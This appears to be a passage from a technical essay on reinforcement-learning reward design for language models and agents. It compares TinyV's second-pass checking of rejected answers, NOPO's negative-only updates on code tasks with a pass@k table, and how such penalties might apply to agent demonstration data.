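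An alternative that needs less compute is *TinyV*, which uses a small model to check only the answers that a simple rule has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the rejected answers in its audit were correct, and that the second check raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points while adding 6% to the time per training step. An agent's developers could likewise send a judge only the actions that differ from the demonstration. Matching actions would keep their reward, which is reliable, and would not be subject to the judge's errors.

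Xu, He and colleagues (2026) study the reverse problem in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. A program that fails a public test is wrong, but one that passes every public test may still contain a bug. Their method, NOPO, therefore learns only from the programs that fail. It multiplies each negative update by the share of the group that passed, which is GUI-Libra's rule with $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $k = 1$.

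Yang and colleagues use the share of matches to judge whether a rejection is correct, whereas Xu and colleagues already trust their rejections and use the share of passes to judge whether the model has found anything better to do. Without this weight, NOPO did worse on new sets of programming problems.

The table shows the chance that at least one of $k$ programs from a 4B model solves a programming problem from the CodeContests dataset.

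| Training | One program | 16 programs | 512 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO performed best with a single attempt but worse than the untrained model with 512 programs. NOPO barely improved single attempts, but its samples together solved many more problems. Rewarding an accepted program makes that program more likely, while penalizing failures leaves the probability spread over everything else. Reliable negative updates can therefore protect variety, and discounting all of them may reduce it. Yang and colleagues similarly keep part of the negative signal to prevent the policy from collapsing too early.

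NOPO would be a poor choice for demonstration data as it stands, because it would ignore the reliable matches and learn only from the doubtful mismatches. But some mismatches are reliable failures, such as a command the software can't parse or a click on an element that doesn't exist. A developer could apply full penalties to those and to actions that failed when someone tried them, and give the other mismatches no negative update. By the same averaging argument, rewarding matches would still lower the menu's probability, but the irrelevant link would lose more probability once a trial had shown that it fails. Neither team has tested this.
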